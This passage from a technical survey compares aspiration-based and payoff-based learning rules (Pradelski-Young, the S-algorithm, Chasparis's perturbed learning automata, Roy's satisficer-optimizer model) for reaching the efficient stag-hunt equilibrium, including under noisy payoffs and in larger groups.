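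In Games A and C, a hare hunter's payoff changes when its partner switches to stag, so an agent can still learn something about its partner from its own payoffs. In Game B the payoff stays the same, so no payoff-based rule can make a hare hunter respond to the switch. Two hare hunters in Game B can coordinate on stag only if they both happen to try it at the same time.

### Benchmarks and moods

In Pradelski and Young's rule, each agent has a benchmark action, which it normally plays, and a benchmark payoff, which serves as its aspiration level. It also has one of four moods.

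| Mood | What the agent plays | How the mood changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Its benchmark action, except that with a small probability ε it experiments with another | If an experiment pays more than the benchmark, the agent may adopt the new action and payoff as its benchmarks. If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, it becomes watchful after a fall and hopeful after a rise. |
| Watchful | Its benchmark action | Discontent if the payoff is below the benchmark again, content if it is back at the benchmark, hopeful if it is above |
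| Hopeful | Its benchmark action | Content with a higher benchmark payoff if the payoff is above the old one again, content if it is back at the benchmark, watchful if it is below |
| Discontent | An action chosen at random every round | Content if the agent accepts its current action and payoff as its new benchmarks |

A content agent accepts an improvement of size Δ with probability ε^G(Δ), and a discontent agent accepts a payoff of u with probability ε^F(u). F and G are decreasing linear functions, so agents accept larger gains and higher payoffs more readily. F must stay between 0 and 1/(2n), where n is the number of agents, and G must stay between 0 and 1/2, so that acceptance is much more likely than an experiment.

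A content agent judges an experiment by how much its payoff rises, while a discontent agent judges by the level of its payoff. Pradelski and Young reason that as an agent tries one action after another, its old benchmark payoff matters less to it and its current payoff matters more. They designed the rule for engineers to build into their agents and don't present it as a description of people.

Their theorem requires at least one pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The game must also be interdependent, which means that, whatever everyone is doing, any group smaller than the whole can change some outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Under these conditions, every stochastically stable state is a pure equilibrium, and no other pure equilibrium has a higher total payoff. In Games A and C, the stable state is both-stag, with a total payoff of 8, compared with 6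 for both-hare. Peyton Young's 1993 model of best-reply learners selects both-hare in the same games.

### From hare to stag in Game A

Pradelski and Young illustrate the theorem with a game whose payoffs are Game A's multiplied by ten, plus ten. In Game A's units, their acceptance functions are F(u) = 0.09 − 0.01u and G(Δ) = 0.5 − 0.1Δ. The table shows one way play can move from both-hare to both-stag.

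| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Content with hare at 3 | Content with hare at 3 |
| 1 | Experiments with stag, gets 0 and rejects it | Hunts hare, gets 2 and becomes watchful |
| 2 | Experiments with stag again, gets 0 and rejects it | Hunts hare, gets 2 and becomes discontent |
| 3 | Hunts hare, gets 2 and becomes watchful | Happens to pick stag, gets 0 and keeps searching |
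| 4 | Hunts hare, gets 2 and becomes discontent | Picks stag again, gets 0 and keeps searching |
| 5 | Happens to pick stag, gets 4 and accepts it | Happens to pick stag, gets 4 and accepts it |
| After | Content with stag at 4 | Content with stag at 4 |

Only the first two rounds need rare events. If ε is one in a hundred, one of the two agents experiments twice in a row about once every 5,000 rounds. Leaving both-stag also takes two experiments in a row, with hare, so the two equilibria are about equally hard to leave. Stag has the advantage because discontent agents accept a payoff of 4 more readily than one of 3. When both agents are searching, the chance that they settle on both-stag is proportional to ε^0.10, and the chance for both-hare is proportional to ε^0.12.

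That advantage is very small at any realistic rate of experimentation. With ε = 0.01, a discontent agent accepts a payoff of 4 with probability 79 percent and a payoff of 3 with probability 76 percent. Once ε is small, making experiments a hundred times rarer raises the ratio of time on stag to time on hare by only about 10 percent, while the wait to leave either equilibrium becomes about ten thousand times longer. Even with the steepest straight line the theorem allows in Game A, the same change raises the ratio by a factor of less than 1.8.

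Pradelski and Young also prove a more general theorem in which F need not be a straight line. If F drops sharply between payoffs of 3 and 4, the same change in ε can multiply the ratio by almost 10. But to place the drop, a designer would need to know roughly what the payoff from a shared stag is. The designer also needs some knowledge of the payoffs to use a straight line, since F and G must stay within their limits for every payoff the game can produce.

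### The condition that Game B fails

Game B is not interdependent, because an agent that hunts hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other agent does. Games A and C are interdependent, because each agent's payoff depends on its partner's action whichever action the agent plays.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover Game B, but we can count experiments there in the same way. Leaving both-stag still takes two experiments in a row by one agent. To leave both-hare, both agents must experiment with stag in the same round, and at least one of them must then accept the result. If only one accepts, it is alone on stag in the next round, soon becomes discontent, and usually settles on hare again because its partner is still playing hare. With the acceptance functions above, the pair spends almost all its time on hare as experiments become rare. It would spend almost all its time on stag only if F(3)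 were greater than 2F(4) + 2G(1), which means that agents accept a payoff of 4 or a gain of 1 almost at once but are slow to accept a payoff of 3.

A tiny change to the payoffs reverses this result. If the payoff to hare against stag were 3.01, the game would be interdependent and the theorem would select both-stag. A hare hunter whose partner experimented twice would raise its benchmark to 3.01, then become discontent after its payoff returned to 3 for two rounds. The reversal requires agents to observe their payoffs exactly and respond to a fall of any size.

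### Efficient outcomes that are not equilibria

Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao described a related rule in 2011 whose long-run outcome need not be an equilibrium. Its agents are either content or discontent. When a content agent's payoff changes, it immediately either accepts its current action and payoff as new benchmarks, with a probability that rises with the payoff, or becomes discontent and tries actions at random. In interdependent games, as experiments become rare, the agents spend almost all their time on the combination of actions with the highest total payoff.

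In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Pradelski and Young's agents end up defecting because mutual defection is the only equilibrium, while Marden and colleagues' agents cooperate if mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The choice of rule matters less in a stag hunt, because both-stag is an equilibrium and also has the highest total. Game B fails the interdependence condition for both rules, and by a similar count, Marden and colleagues' agents also end up playing hare there.

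The better rule depends on who controls the agents. Pradelski and Young mention wind farms, where a designer wants to maximize total power and can program every turbine. Such a designer can accept an outcome that is not an equilibrium, but an agent could then gain by abandoning the rule and pursuing its own payoff.

### Starting high and coming down

Stimpson and Goodrich adapted the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to any number of agents and actions. In their version, later called the S-algorithm, an agent starts with a high aspiration level. As in the original rule, it repeats an action that satisfies it, and its aspiration level moves a fixed share of the way towards each payoff. When dissatisfied, it chooses at random among all its actions, including the one it just played. The basic version has no trembles, so once an outcome satisfies every agent, they repeat it forever.

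Suppose two agents in Game A start with an aspiration level of 4. Until their aspirations fall to 3, only a shared stag satisfies either of them, so both choose at random and have a one-in-four chance of sharing a stag in each round. With a step size of 0.01, this takes about 50 rounds, and the chance that the pair has not shared a stag by then is less than one in a million. With a step size of 0.1, it takes only five or six rounds, and roughly one pair in five would not have shared a stag by then.

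Agents are even less likely to fail to coordinate on stag in Game B, where hare has a higher payoff and aspirations fall more slowly. A hare hunter still cannot detect its partner's attempts at stag. But when both agents start with high aspirations, they are dissatisfied at the same time, so their attempts coincide even without trembles.

Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, turned this argument into a guarantee. They call an outcome near-efficient if no other outcome would improve every agent's payoff by more than a chosen tolerance τ. The agents reach a near-efficient outcome with probability at least q if their step size is no larger than

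ρτ · ln(1 − 1/mⁿ) / [(h − l) · ln(1 − q)],

where n agents have m actions each, and h and l are the highest and lowest payoffs. The factor ρ is the share of time, while only near-efficient outcomes satisfy everyone, in which the agents have some chance of playing one. In Game A, ρ is 1 and a tolerance just under 1 excludes both-hare. For a 99 percent chance of both-stag, the formula then gives a step size of about 0.016.

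The guarantee also requires initial aspirations to meet three conditions. No outcome may give all agents at least what they aspire to, each agent must aspire to at least the average of all its possible payoffs, and each must aspire to at least the lowest payoff it would get in any near-efficient outcome. In the three stag hunts, the last condition requires initial aspirations of at least 4.

### Low and unequal starting points

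The next table gives the chance that two agents end up hunting stag together when one or both start lower. These chances follow from the algorithm with a step size of 0.01 and a random first action.

| Initial aspiration levels | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 4 | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| One 4, the other 2.5 | Nearly certain | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Both 2.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

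In Games B and C, an agent that aspires to 2.5 is satisfied with hare whatever its partner does. Once it tries hare, it never switches back, and its partner eventually lowers its own aspirations and plays hare too. In Game A, the same agent gets only 2 from hare whenever its partner tries stag, so it starts searching again.

Initial aspirations that are too high do little harm if both agents share them. Two agents in Game A that start at 40 choose at random for about 300 rounds before a shared stag can satisfy them, and then behave like agents that started at 4. But if one agent in Game B starts at 40 and the other at 4, the second agent's aspirations fall below 3 after about 90 rounds and it settles on hare, while the first would not accept a shared stag for nearly 300 rounds. Stimpson and Goodrich therefore say initial aspirations must be "high and similar" for a group to be likely to cooperate.

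Equal starting aspirations can also fail when the best compromise pays the agents different amounts. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, tested a game in which one agent has an action that always pays it 88. The best compromise pays that agent 100 and its partner 75. When both started with aspirations of 100, the first agent's aspirations fell to 88 and it settled on the safe action before its partner was ready to accept 75. Random starting aspirations sometimes avoided this. Hare in Game B is also a safe action, but a shared stag pays both agents 4, so agents that start with equal aspirations become willing to accept it at the same time.

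### How it compares with other learners

Crandall and Goodrich also simulated a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 100 each, two hare hunters get 50 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 125 while its partner gets 75. Hunting stag is better only if the partner does so with probability above 7/8, a slightly higher threshold than in Game C. They ran 50 trials of 200,000 rounds, with a step size of 0.01 for the S-algorithm.

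The S-algorithm's agents learned to hunt stag together, while three other payoff-based learners ended up hunting hare. These were Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value; WoLF-PHC, a Q-learning variant that adjusts faster when it is losing; and Exp3, which is designed to do about as well as the best single action would have done. All three compare actions by their past payoffs, and in this game a few lone attempts at stag greatly reduce an agent's payoff.

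The S-algorithm succeeded whether its agents' aspirations started at their highest possible payoff or at a random level between 50 and 100. But two hare hunters earn 50, so neither version tested agents that would have accepted hare from the start. In 50 randomly generated games with two agents and five actions each, the S-algorithm's agents settled within about 100 rounds, while the other learners had not settled after 15,000.

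Crandall and Goodrich proved that every two-agent game has some combination of aspiration levels from which the S-algorithm can find a near-efficient outcome. Some games with three agents have no such combination. Among randomly generated three-agent games with two actions per agent, 2.62 percent lacked one when there were only two possible payoffs, and 0.38 percent lacked one when there were ten.

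### Choosing a starting level without the payoff table

An agent that doesn't know its highest possible payoff can estimate it by playing at random for a while and recording the best payoff it receives. In a two-agent stag hunt, 16 rounds are enough for a 99 percent chance of sharing a stag at least once. But both agents have to explore at the same time. If one has already settled on hare, the other will never receive the stag payoff of 4 and will set its aspirations too low.

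Crandall and Goodrich (2004) also give a version that corrects a bad start. When an agent is satisfied and its aspiration level is close to its payoff, it occasionally raises its aspiration to slightly above the highest payoff it has received. They proved that, with suitable settings, agents then play near-efficient outcomes as large a share of the time as desired, in the same class of games as before. This version can also adapt when the game changes, which the basic S-algorithm cannot do once its agents are satisfied.

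These trembles are much larger than those in Chasparis and colleagues' algorithm, and the difference matters in Game B. Suppose two hare hunters have each shared a stag before, so both remember a payoff of 4. If one trembles, its aspiration rises to just above 4, and it keeps trying stag for about 50 rounds before hare satisfies it again. If its partner also trembles during that time, they will probably end up hunting stag together. With a step size of 0.01 and a tremble probability of one in a thousand, these rules imply a wait of roughly 11,000 rounds for this to happen. If an agent trembles when both are already hunting stag, both still expect about 4 and almost always return to stag. But if two hare hunters have never shared a stag, trembles raise their aspirations only slightly above 3, and they are dissatisfied too briefly to have much chance of trying stag at the same time.

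### Adding agents

Random search becomes much slower in larger groups. Suppose ten agents play a version of Game B in which a stag hunter gets 4 only if all ten hunt stag, and otherwise gets nothing. If they all choose at random, they all pick stag in about one round out of 1,024. The initial exploration would have to last about 4,700 rounds to give them a 99 percent chance of seeing a payoff of 4.

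Aspirations also have to fall more slowly so that the agents have time to all choose stag in the same round. For the same 99 percent chance of success, Crandall and Goodrich's formula gives a step size of about 1 in 19,000 for ten agents and 1 in 19 million for twenty. They describe the formula as pessimistic for many games, but here it is only about twice as strict as it needs to be. Because aspirations fall so slowly, ten agents whose aspirations started at 8 instead of 4 would need about 18,000 rounds before even a shared stag satisfied them.

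Simulations of a related game show the same difficulty. Stimpson and Goodrich studied a social dilemma in which each agent divides units of a resource between itself and the group. They scaled payoffs so that everyone earns 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. With a step size of 0.01, average payoffs were nearly 1 for two agents but approached 0.5 for ten agents with a moderate number of units. Stimpson and Goodrich note in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?* that agents who choose completely at random also earn 0.5.

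Other completely uncoupled rules face similar limits. Pradelski and Young cite a result by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour that the time such learning takes to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Yakov Babichenko found that reaching an efficient outcome can also take exponentially long. These are worst cases over all games. Pradelski and Young suggest that their rule might reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in some games if agents experiment at a moderate rate, but they leave that question open.

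## Learning from noisy payoffs

Learning rules for agents that see only their own payoffs usually assume that they measure those payoffs exactly. But a wireless node can only estimate how well a link performs, and an error can make a satisficer abandon a good action. Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, proposed a rule in which a single bad payoff has much less effect. Two agents who follow it tend to hunt stag together in simulations, but no theorem yet guarantees this when the errors have a fixed size.

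### What one unlucky payoff does

Suppose two agents in Game A hunt stag and aspire to a payoff of 4. They use the aspiration rule from earlier sections, so the probability of switching is 0.2 times the amount by which the payoff falls short of the aspiration. Each agent measures its payoff with a random error between −0.5 and 0.5.

An agent that measures a shared stag at 3.7 switches to hare with 6 percent probability. Averaged over all measurement errors, each agent switches with 2.5 percent probability per round, so one of the two leaves stag about every 20 rounds. Its partner then gets about 0 and will probably leave too. At these aspiration levels, they need another 17 or 18 rounds on average to share a stag again. With exact payoffs, they would have stayed on stag until one of them trembled.

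If nothing else changed, the pair would share a stag only about half the time. But these losses also lower the agents' aspirations, so a low measurement is less likely to leave them dissatisfied. An agent that aspires to 3.7, for example, stays satisfied with a shared stag unless its measurement is more than 0.3 too low. The table shows where aspirations settle in Game A if they move slowly enough to match average payoffs. These figures are calculated from the rule, not taken from published results.

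| Largest measurement error | Aspiration level | Share of rounds in which both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.94 | 97 percent |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 83 percent |
| 1 | 3.43 | 64 percent |

Noise also disturbs hare hunters, which can help them reach stag. In Game B, a pair hunting hare stays on hare if the only disturbance is rare trembles, but with errors of up to 0.5, both agents are sometimes dissatisfied at the same time and can switch to stag together. But the same noise keeps them from staying on stag. By the same calculation, both hunt stag in about 78 percent of rounds in Game B and 75 percent in Game C.

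One remedy is to judge an action by its average payoff over many rounds. An average of 100 independent measurements has about a tenth of the error of a single one. But the average is informative only if the partner also keeps its action fixed during those rounds. Chasparis mentions an earlier rule that uses exploration phases, in which all agents keep their actions fixed at the same time. This requires a common schedule, which is hard to arrange if the agents don't communicate.

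### A probability for each action

In Chasparis's rule, an agent holds a probability for each action and adjusts it a little after every round. Chasparis extended the rule to noisy payoffs in November 2025, in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, and its sequel, Part B. In the 2025 version, each agent does the following in every round:

1. It picks an action according to its current probabilities. With a small probability λ, it trembles and picks any action with equal probability.
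2. It measures its payoff as ũ = u + v, where u is the true payoff and v is an error no larger than a fixed bound.
3. It raises the probability x of the action it has just played to x + εφ(1 − x), and lowers the others in proportion. The factor φ equals ũ if the payoff is at least the aspiration level ρ. Otherwise, φ is ũ + c(ũ − ρ) or a small positive number h, whichever is larger.
4. It changes its aspiration level to ρ + εν(ũ − ρ).

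The step size ε determines how fast the probabilities change, and c determines how strongly a shortfall reduces the reinforcement. Aspirations move more slowly than probabilities because their step size is εν, and ν shrinks with ε. This gives an agent time to explore before it forgets how well it used to do. In the 2018 version, aspirations moved faster than probabilities.

All payoffs must be positive, so the examples below again add 1 to every payoff, which makes a shared stag worth 5 and a shared hare 4. Suppose an agent in Game A hunts stag with a probability of 90 percent and aspires to 5. With ε and ν at 0.06, h at 0.04 and c at 10, as in Part A's simulation, one round of hunting stag has the following effects:

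| What happens | Measured payoff | φ | New probability of stag | New aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag, no error | 5 | 5 | 93 percent | 5 |
| Both hunt stag, error of −0.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 90.36 percent | 4.9986 |
| The partner hunts hare, no error | 1 | 0.04 | 90.02 percent | 4.9856 |

In the second row, φ is 4.6 + 10 × (4.6 − 5) = 0.6, so the probability of stag rises by 0.06 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.36 percentage points. A satisficer under the earlier rule might have left stag after this payoff. Under this rule, the probability of the action just played rises after every round, however bad the payoff, and errors affect only the size of the increase. The agent becomes less likely to hunt stag only after it tries hare.

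### Why the aspiration level favours stag

Without the aspiration level, φ would equal the measured payoff, and the agents would settle on both-hare in Game A. An agent that trembles from both-stag to hare while its partner stays gets a payoff of 3, compared with 1 for a tremble from both-hare to stag. The tremble to hare therefore reinforces the new action three times as strongly, so a habit of hunting hare develops more easily.

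With the aspiration level, both trembles are disappointing, since an agent used to 5 gets 3 and one used to 4 gets 1. If c is large enough, φ equals h in both cases, so hare loses the advantage it had as the less harmful mistake. Part B estimates that a new habit is then equally unlikely to form from either equilibrium. If one does form, one agent hunts stag and the other hare, and either can gain by matching its partner. The agent that switches gets 5 if both end up on stag and 4 if both end up on hare. Higher payoffs reinforce an action more strongly, so this favours stag.

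### What the theorems guarantee

The 2018 paper analyses exact payoffs. It states that as trembles and h go to zero, agents in a class of coordination games spend all their time in payoff-dominant equilibria, but it only sketches the proof of this last step. In this class, every equilibrium must have a deviation that leaves all agents worse off, including the deviator. Both-hare has such a deviation only in Game A, so the 2018 result covers only that game.

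Part A allows noise of a fixed size in any game with positive payoffs. It requires every measured payoff to exceed h, and ε times any measured payoff to be below 1. In the example above, errors could be almost as large as 0.96. Part A proves that as trembles become rare, the agents spend almost all their time in states where each keeps repeating the same action. But its theorem doesn't determine which of these states they reach, or even exclude one in which a single agent keeps hunting stag alone.

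Part B narrows this down for weakly acyclic games. In such a game, agents can reach an equilibrium from any combination of actions by changing their actions one at a time, with each agent gaining from its own change. When ε is small enough, only equilibria survive, and only the payoff-dominant ones survive if agents can reach them from every non-equilibrium outcome through best replies. In all three stag hunts, an agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag does best by switching to stag, so by Part B, only both-stag survives.

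However, Part B's proof lets the largest possible error shrink to zero.

| Result | Stag hunts covered | Payoff noise | Outcome selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper | Game A | None | Both-stag |
| Part A | Games A, B and C | Fixed bound | Not determined |
| Part B | Games A, B and C | Bound shrinks to zero | Both-stag |

None of the three results guarantees a shared stag under a fixed amount of noise. Game C suggests that this gap matters, because hare against stag yields 4.5 there after we add 1, and an error of up to 0.5 can make that payoff look almost as good as the 5 from a shared stag. The rule then sometimes reinforces hare strongly. A player who switches alone from both-hare to stag never measures more than 1.5, so stag gets only the minimum reinforcement.

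With the settings above, the pair therefore leaves both-stag much more easily than both-hare. If trembles become vanishingly rare first and ε then shrinks, the pair ends up hunting hare. This follows from the rule but isn't a published theorem. The same noise doesn't reverse the result in Game A, where the measured payoff from hunting hare against stag never exceeds 3.5.

### What the simulations add

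The simulations use Game A with 1 added to every payoff. In Part B, pairs that followed the full rule hunted stag together more often as the runs grew longer, approaching 100 percent of rounds with and without noise. Pairs without an aspiration level rarely did so. Each average comes from only ten runs. Part A's simulation shows the same contrast, but its largest error is 0.02, a fiftieth of the difference between the payoffs for a shared stag and a shared hare, so it provides little evidence about how the rule performs in a very noisy environment.

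The pairs also probably didn't reach stag the way the theorem describes. The theorem assumes that trembles never coincide, so one agent has to acquire a habit of hunting stag alone before its partner joins it. Part B's simulations set ε and ν to 0.06, h and λ to 0.04, and c to 30. With these values, the paper's estimate of the chance that such a habit forms after one tremble is less than one in 10²⁹⁷.

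A more plausible route is that both agents tremble to stag in the same round. With these settings, each trembles to stag in 2 percent of rounds, so both do so at once about once in 2,500 rounds. Hunting stag together once raises each agent's probability of hunting stag from almost zero to about 30 percent. A rough calculation suggests that one in seven of these joint trembles leads the pair to settle on stag, so the wait is somewhat under 20,000 rounds. The rule therefore seems to work in practice only if agents tremble often enough for joint trembles to occur.

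### Global games

In global games, another well-known theory of noisy payoffs, a small error leads players to hunt hare. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the theory in 1993 to study players who reason about one another but are slightly unsure which game they are in, because each sees the payoffs with a small private error before choosing an action.

Suppose a shared stag pays 4, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and hare always pays Q, so that Game B is the case where Q is 3. Q is drawn at random from a range that extends below 0 and above 4. If both players knew Q exactly, both-stag and both-hare would be equilibria whenever Q was between 0 and 4. With private errors, only one way of playing survives the following argument:

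1. A player whose estimate of Q is below 0 hunts stag whatever the partner does.
2. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks the partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The partner therefore hunts stag with a probability of at least one half, which makes stag worth at least 2 on average. This player also hunts stag.
3. Players with slightly higher estimates can now count on those just below them, so they hunt stag too. The argument continues upwards until hare is worth as much as an even chance of a shared stag, which happens when Q is 2.
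4. The same argument works downwards from estimates above 4, where hare is always better, and also stops at 2.

Players therefore hunt stag when their estimate is below 2 and hare when it is above 2. This is the risk-dominant action in each case, so both hunt hare in Game B, where Q is 3. Smaller errors don't move the cutoff, as long as they remain private.

This argument doesn't apply to satisficers. It requires players who know how payoffs depend on both actions and can work out what a partner with a slightly different estimate would do. A satisficer has no such beliefs, and encounters the error only in the payoff it receives after acting. The argument also starts from extreme values of Q at which one action is always better. Two satisficers who keep playing Game B never encounter those values, and wouldn't reason about them if they did.

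People in the laboratory didn't follow the theory closely either. In one experiment, groups of eight played 100 rounds of a stag hunt in which a shared stag paid 500, a lone stag hunter got 100 and the payoff for hare changed every round. Some groups saw the exact payoff for hare, and others received private estimates of it. In theory, players with private estimates switch from stag to hare at a cutoff of 300, while players who always coordinate on the better outcome switch only at 500. Play approached the payoff-dominant cutoff of 500 in both conditions, with little difference between them.

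Individual cutoffs ranged from 289 to 511 among people with private estimates, and from 344 to 504 among those who saw the exact payoff. The most common single cutoff was 500. The design may have made coordination easier than it would be between strangers who meet once. In every round, each person played against all seven others and received the average payoff, then learned the true value of hare and how many people had chosen each action.

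Participants' accounts suggest that many adjusted from experience instead of reasoning through the theory. In most groups, people began with high cutoffs, hoping others would hunt stag too. In the groups that ended with lower cutoffs, many members had started low, and the others lowered theirs after failing to coordinate with them. Those who lowered their cutoffs resemble satisficers whose aspirations start high and fall when their partners settle for less, although the experiment didn't measure aspirations.

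## Satisficers among agents of other kinds

Two satisficers tend to reach both-stag when their aspirations move slowly. Roy found that when a satisficer is paired with an agent that plays best replies but sometimes makes mistakes, the satisficer's aspirations have to move quickly for the pair to reach both-stag. This result depends on the game. In Game B, such mistakes leave the pair on hare no matter how quickly the aspirations move.

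### One satisficer and one optimizer

In Roy's model, the satisficer follows the same kind of aspiration rule as the players in Karandikar and colleagues' model, and the step size again sets how fast its aspirations move. The other player is an optimizer that knows this rule. Each round, it works out how likely the satisficer is to hunt stag and picks the action with the higher payoff that round, without considering later rounds.

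If neither player makes mistakes, they end up either both hunting stag forever or both hunting hare forever. Neither player can keep hunting stag alone, because the optimizer always gains by matching its partner. A high initial aspiration level makes it more likely that both will hunt stag, while a low one can lead both to hunt hare.

In one of Roy's examples, hunting stag gives a payoff of 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare gives 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if the other player hunts hare, so the optimizer prefers stag when the satisficer is more than 50 percent likely to hunt it. To see the effect of a mistake, suppose the satisficer switches with a probability equal to its shortfall, capped at 99 percent, and has a step size of one half.

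A satisficer and an optimizer are both hunting hare, and the satisficer aspires to a payoff of 1. The optimizer then hunts stag by mistake, which gives the satisficer 3 and raises its aspiration level to 2. The optimizer returns to hare in the next round, so the satisficer gets only 1. This is 1 less than it aspires to, so it will switch to stag with 99 percent probability. The optimizer anticipates the switch and hunts stag too. If the satisficer stays on hare, it gets 3 again and the sequence repeats until they share a stag.

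Speed matters because the brief payoff of 3 has to raise the aspiration level enough for the next payoff of 1 to be a sharp disappointment. Let q be the probability of stag above which the optimizer prefers stag, and let s be the shortfall at which the satisficer switches with probability q. Let h be the payoff to hare against stag, and b the payoff when both hunt hare. A single mistake then always leads from hare to stag if

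step size > s/(h − b).

In the example, q and s are both 0.5 and h − b is 2, so the step size must exceed 0.25. Roy's other example raises the payoff for a shared stag to 10. The optimizer then hunts stag once the satisficer's probability of doing so exceeds one-eighth, and any step size above 0.0625 is enough.

Two satisficers need long memories because they have to become dissatisfied with hare at the same time. Here, only one player has to become dissatisfied, because the other follows as soon as it expects the switch.

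### Aspirations can also move too fast

The optimizer's mistakes can also end both-stag play. The table shows what follows one mistake in the example with a shared stag worth 4, with figures calculated from the rules.

| Step size | After a mistake at both-hare | After a mistake at both-stag | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost always back to hare | Almost always back to stag | The pair stays where it started for a very long time |
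| 0.5 | Always on to stag | Back to stag 99 times in 100 | Both-stag about 99 percent of the time |
| 0.8 | Always on to stag | On to hare more than 99 times in 100 | Both-stag about half the time |

With a step size of 0.8, a single payoff of 0 lowers the satisficer's aspiration level from 4 to 0.8. The satisficer then probably switches to hare, as the optimizer expects, and the payoff of 1 is now good enough. With a step size of 0.5, the aspiration level falls only to 2, so a payoff of 1 is too low and the pair usually goes back to stag.

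A draft of Roy's 2000 paper states a stronger result, that the pair spends almost all its time on stag at any step size above the minimum. Its proof shows only that a mistake is more likely to move the pair from hare to stag than from stag to hare. This guarantees stag more than half the time, and the last row of the table comes close to that limit. Aspirations therefore have to move fast enough for the pair to leave hare but slowly enough for the satisficer to remember the payoff from stag.

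### Whose mistakes they are

Speed stops mattering if only the satisficer makes mistakes. These mistakes randomly change its aspiration level, which Roy caps at the highest payoff in the game. When both players hunt stag, the satisficer already gets that payoff, so no mistake can make it leave. When both hunt hare, a mistaken rise in its aspiration level can lead it to try stag, and may end with both hunting stag. The pair therefore spends almost all its time on stag in the long run.

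The cap on aspirations is essential to this argument, because without it a satisficer playing stag could come to expect more than 4 and stop playing stag. Roy conjectures that speed would then matter again. If both players make mistakes, the condition on speed is the same as when only the optimizer does.

### The optimizer's mistake in Games A, B and C

Roy's theorems cover games like Game C, where hare has a higher payoff against stag than against hare. The same reasoning extends to the other two games. The next table shows what happens to a satisficer who is playing hare and aspires to a payoff of 3 when the optimizer hunts stag once by mistake.

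| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer's payoff during the mistake | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Shortfall that follows | 1, at once | None | Less than 0.5, one round later |
| Switching probability above which the optimizer joins in | 0.6 | 0.75 | 6/7 |

In Game A, the mistake disappoints the satisficer immediately, however slowly its aspirations move. In Game C, the satisficer would have to switch with a probability above 6/7 after losing less than half a point, and only a very sensitive one would do that. The satisficers in Chasparis and colleagues' network simulation switched with a probability of 0.2 per point of shortfall. At that rate, Roy's condition fails in Game C no matter how fast or slowly aspirations move. The optimizer has no reason to change its forecast after such a mild reaction, so it stays on hare.

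In Game B, the mistake has no effect on the satisficer. The optimizer's mistakes can stop the pair from hunting stag together but never from hunting hare together, so if only the optimizer errs, both will hunt hare almost all the time in the long run.

Roy also considers an optimizer that plans ahead. If it is patient, it can hunt stag for a few rounds, getting a payoff of 0 each time, until the satisficer's aspiration rises above the usual payoff from hare. The optimizer then switches to hare, which drops the satisficer's payoff below its aspiration, and the satisficer begins to try stag. The optimizer gains overall if a shared stag is worth enough more than a shared hare. This strategy works in Game C but not in Game B, where hare always yields 3.

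### When agents can choose the rule

In *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games*, Dziubiński and Roy (2007) asked whether satisficing survives when agents can switch between it and optimizing, and optimizers give up a small amount of payoff for information about what others are doing.

In their model, a very large population plays a game with two actions, High and Low, and everyone keeps meeting new partners. Two agents who play High get σ each, two who play Low get a smaller amount δ each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. All satisficers share a fixed aspiration level α. The average payoffs of the two groups are public, and agents gradually move from the group with the lower average to the one with the higher average.

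Let a be the share of the population that satisfices, μ the share of satisficers on High, and x the share of the whole population on High. Let D be the satisficers' average payoff minus the optimizers' average payoff after their cost. The population then changes according to two equations:

da/dt = κ₁[(1 − a)g(D) − a g(−D)]

dμ/dt = κ₂[(1 − μ)x f(α) + (1 − μ)(1 − x)f(α − δ) − μ(1 − x)f(α)]

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the speeds. The functions f and g are zero for negative numbers and zero, and increase above that. The first equation moves agents towards the more successful rule. In the second, the three terms describe satisficers who switch actions:

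- Those on Low who meet someone on High get 0, fall short by α and may move to High.
- Those on Low who meet someone else on Low get δ and may also move to High, but only if α is above δ.
- Those on High who meet someone on Low get 0 and may move to Low.

### High and low aspirations

When aspirations are high (above δ but no higher than σ), the population can end up with everyone satisficing and playing High. This happens whenever the initial share of satisficers on High is slightly more than δ/(δ + σ). The optimizers then play High too, so satisficers on High are rarely disappointed, while those on Low keep switching. Once nearly everyone plays High, optimizers earn the same as satisficers minus the cost of optimizing, so they gradually switch to satisficing.

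If aspirations are only slightly above δ, a mixed outcome can also be stable for some levels of the cost. In this outcome, all the optimizers play Low, while equal numbers of satisficers keep switching in each direction between High and Low. Dziubiński and Roy simulate a case in which High yields 5, Low yields 2, the aspiration level is 2.15 and the cost is 0.1. Solving their equations with these values gives a population in which 93 percent satisfice, and only about 6 percent of the satisficers play High. Both rules survive, but the average payoff after costs is about 1.8, slightly lower than if everyone satisficed on Low. With an aspiration level of 2.7 and a cost of 1, the mixed outcome no longer exists and everyone ends up playing High.

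When aspirations are at or below δ, the second equation shrinks to

dμ/dt = κ₂ f(α)(1 − a)(ξ − μ),

where ξ is the share of optimizers on High, normally 0 or 1. Satisficers drift towards whatever the optimizers are doing, because that is what disappoints them least often. But the optimizers also earn less after their cost as the satisficers come to match them. Once they have all changed rules, the drift stops, and the satisficers stay at whatever mixture they have reached.

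A higher cost makes the optimizers give up sooner and can leave more of this mismatch in place. The next figures follow from Dziubiński and Roy's formulas for the same payoffs.

| Cost of playing best replies | Initial share of satisficers on High must exceed | Final share on High is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 31 percent | 97 percent |
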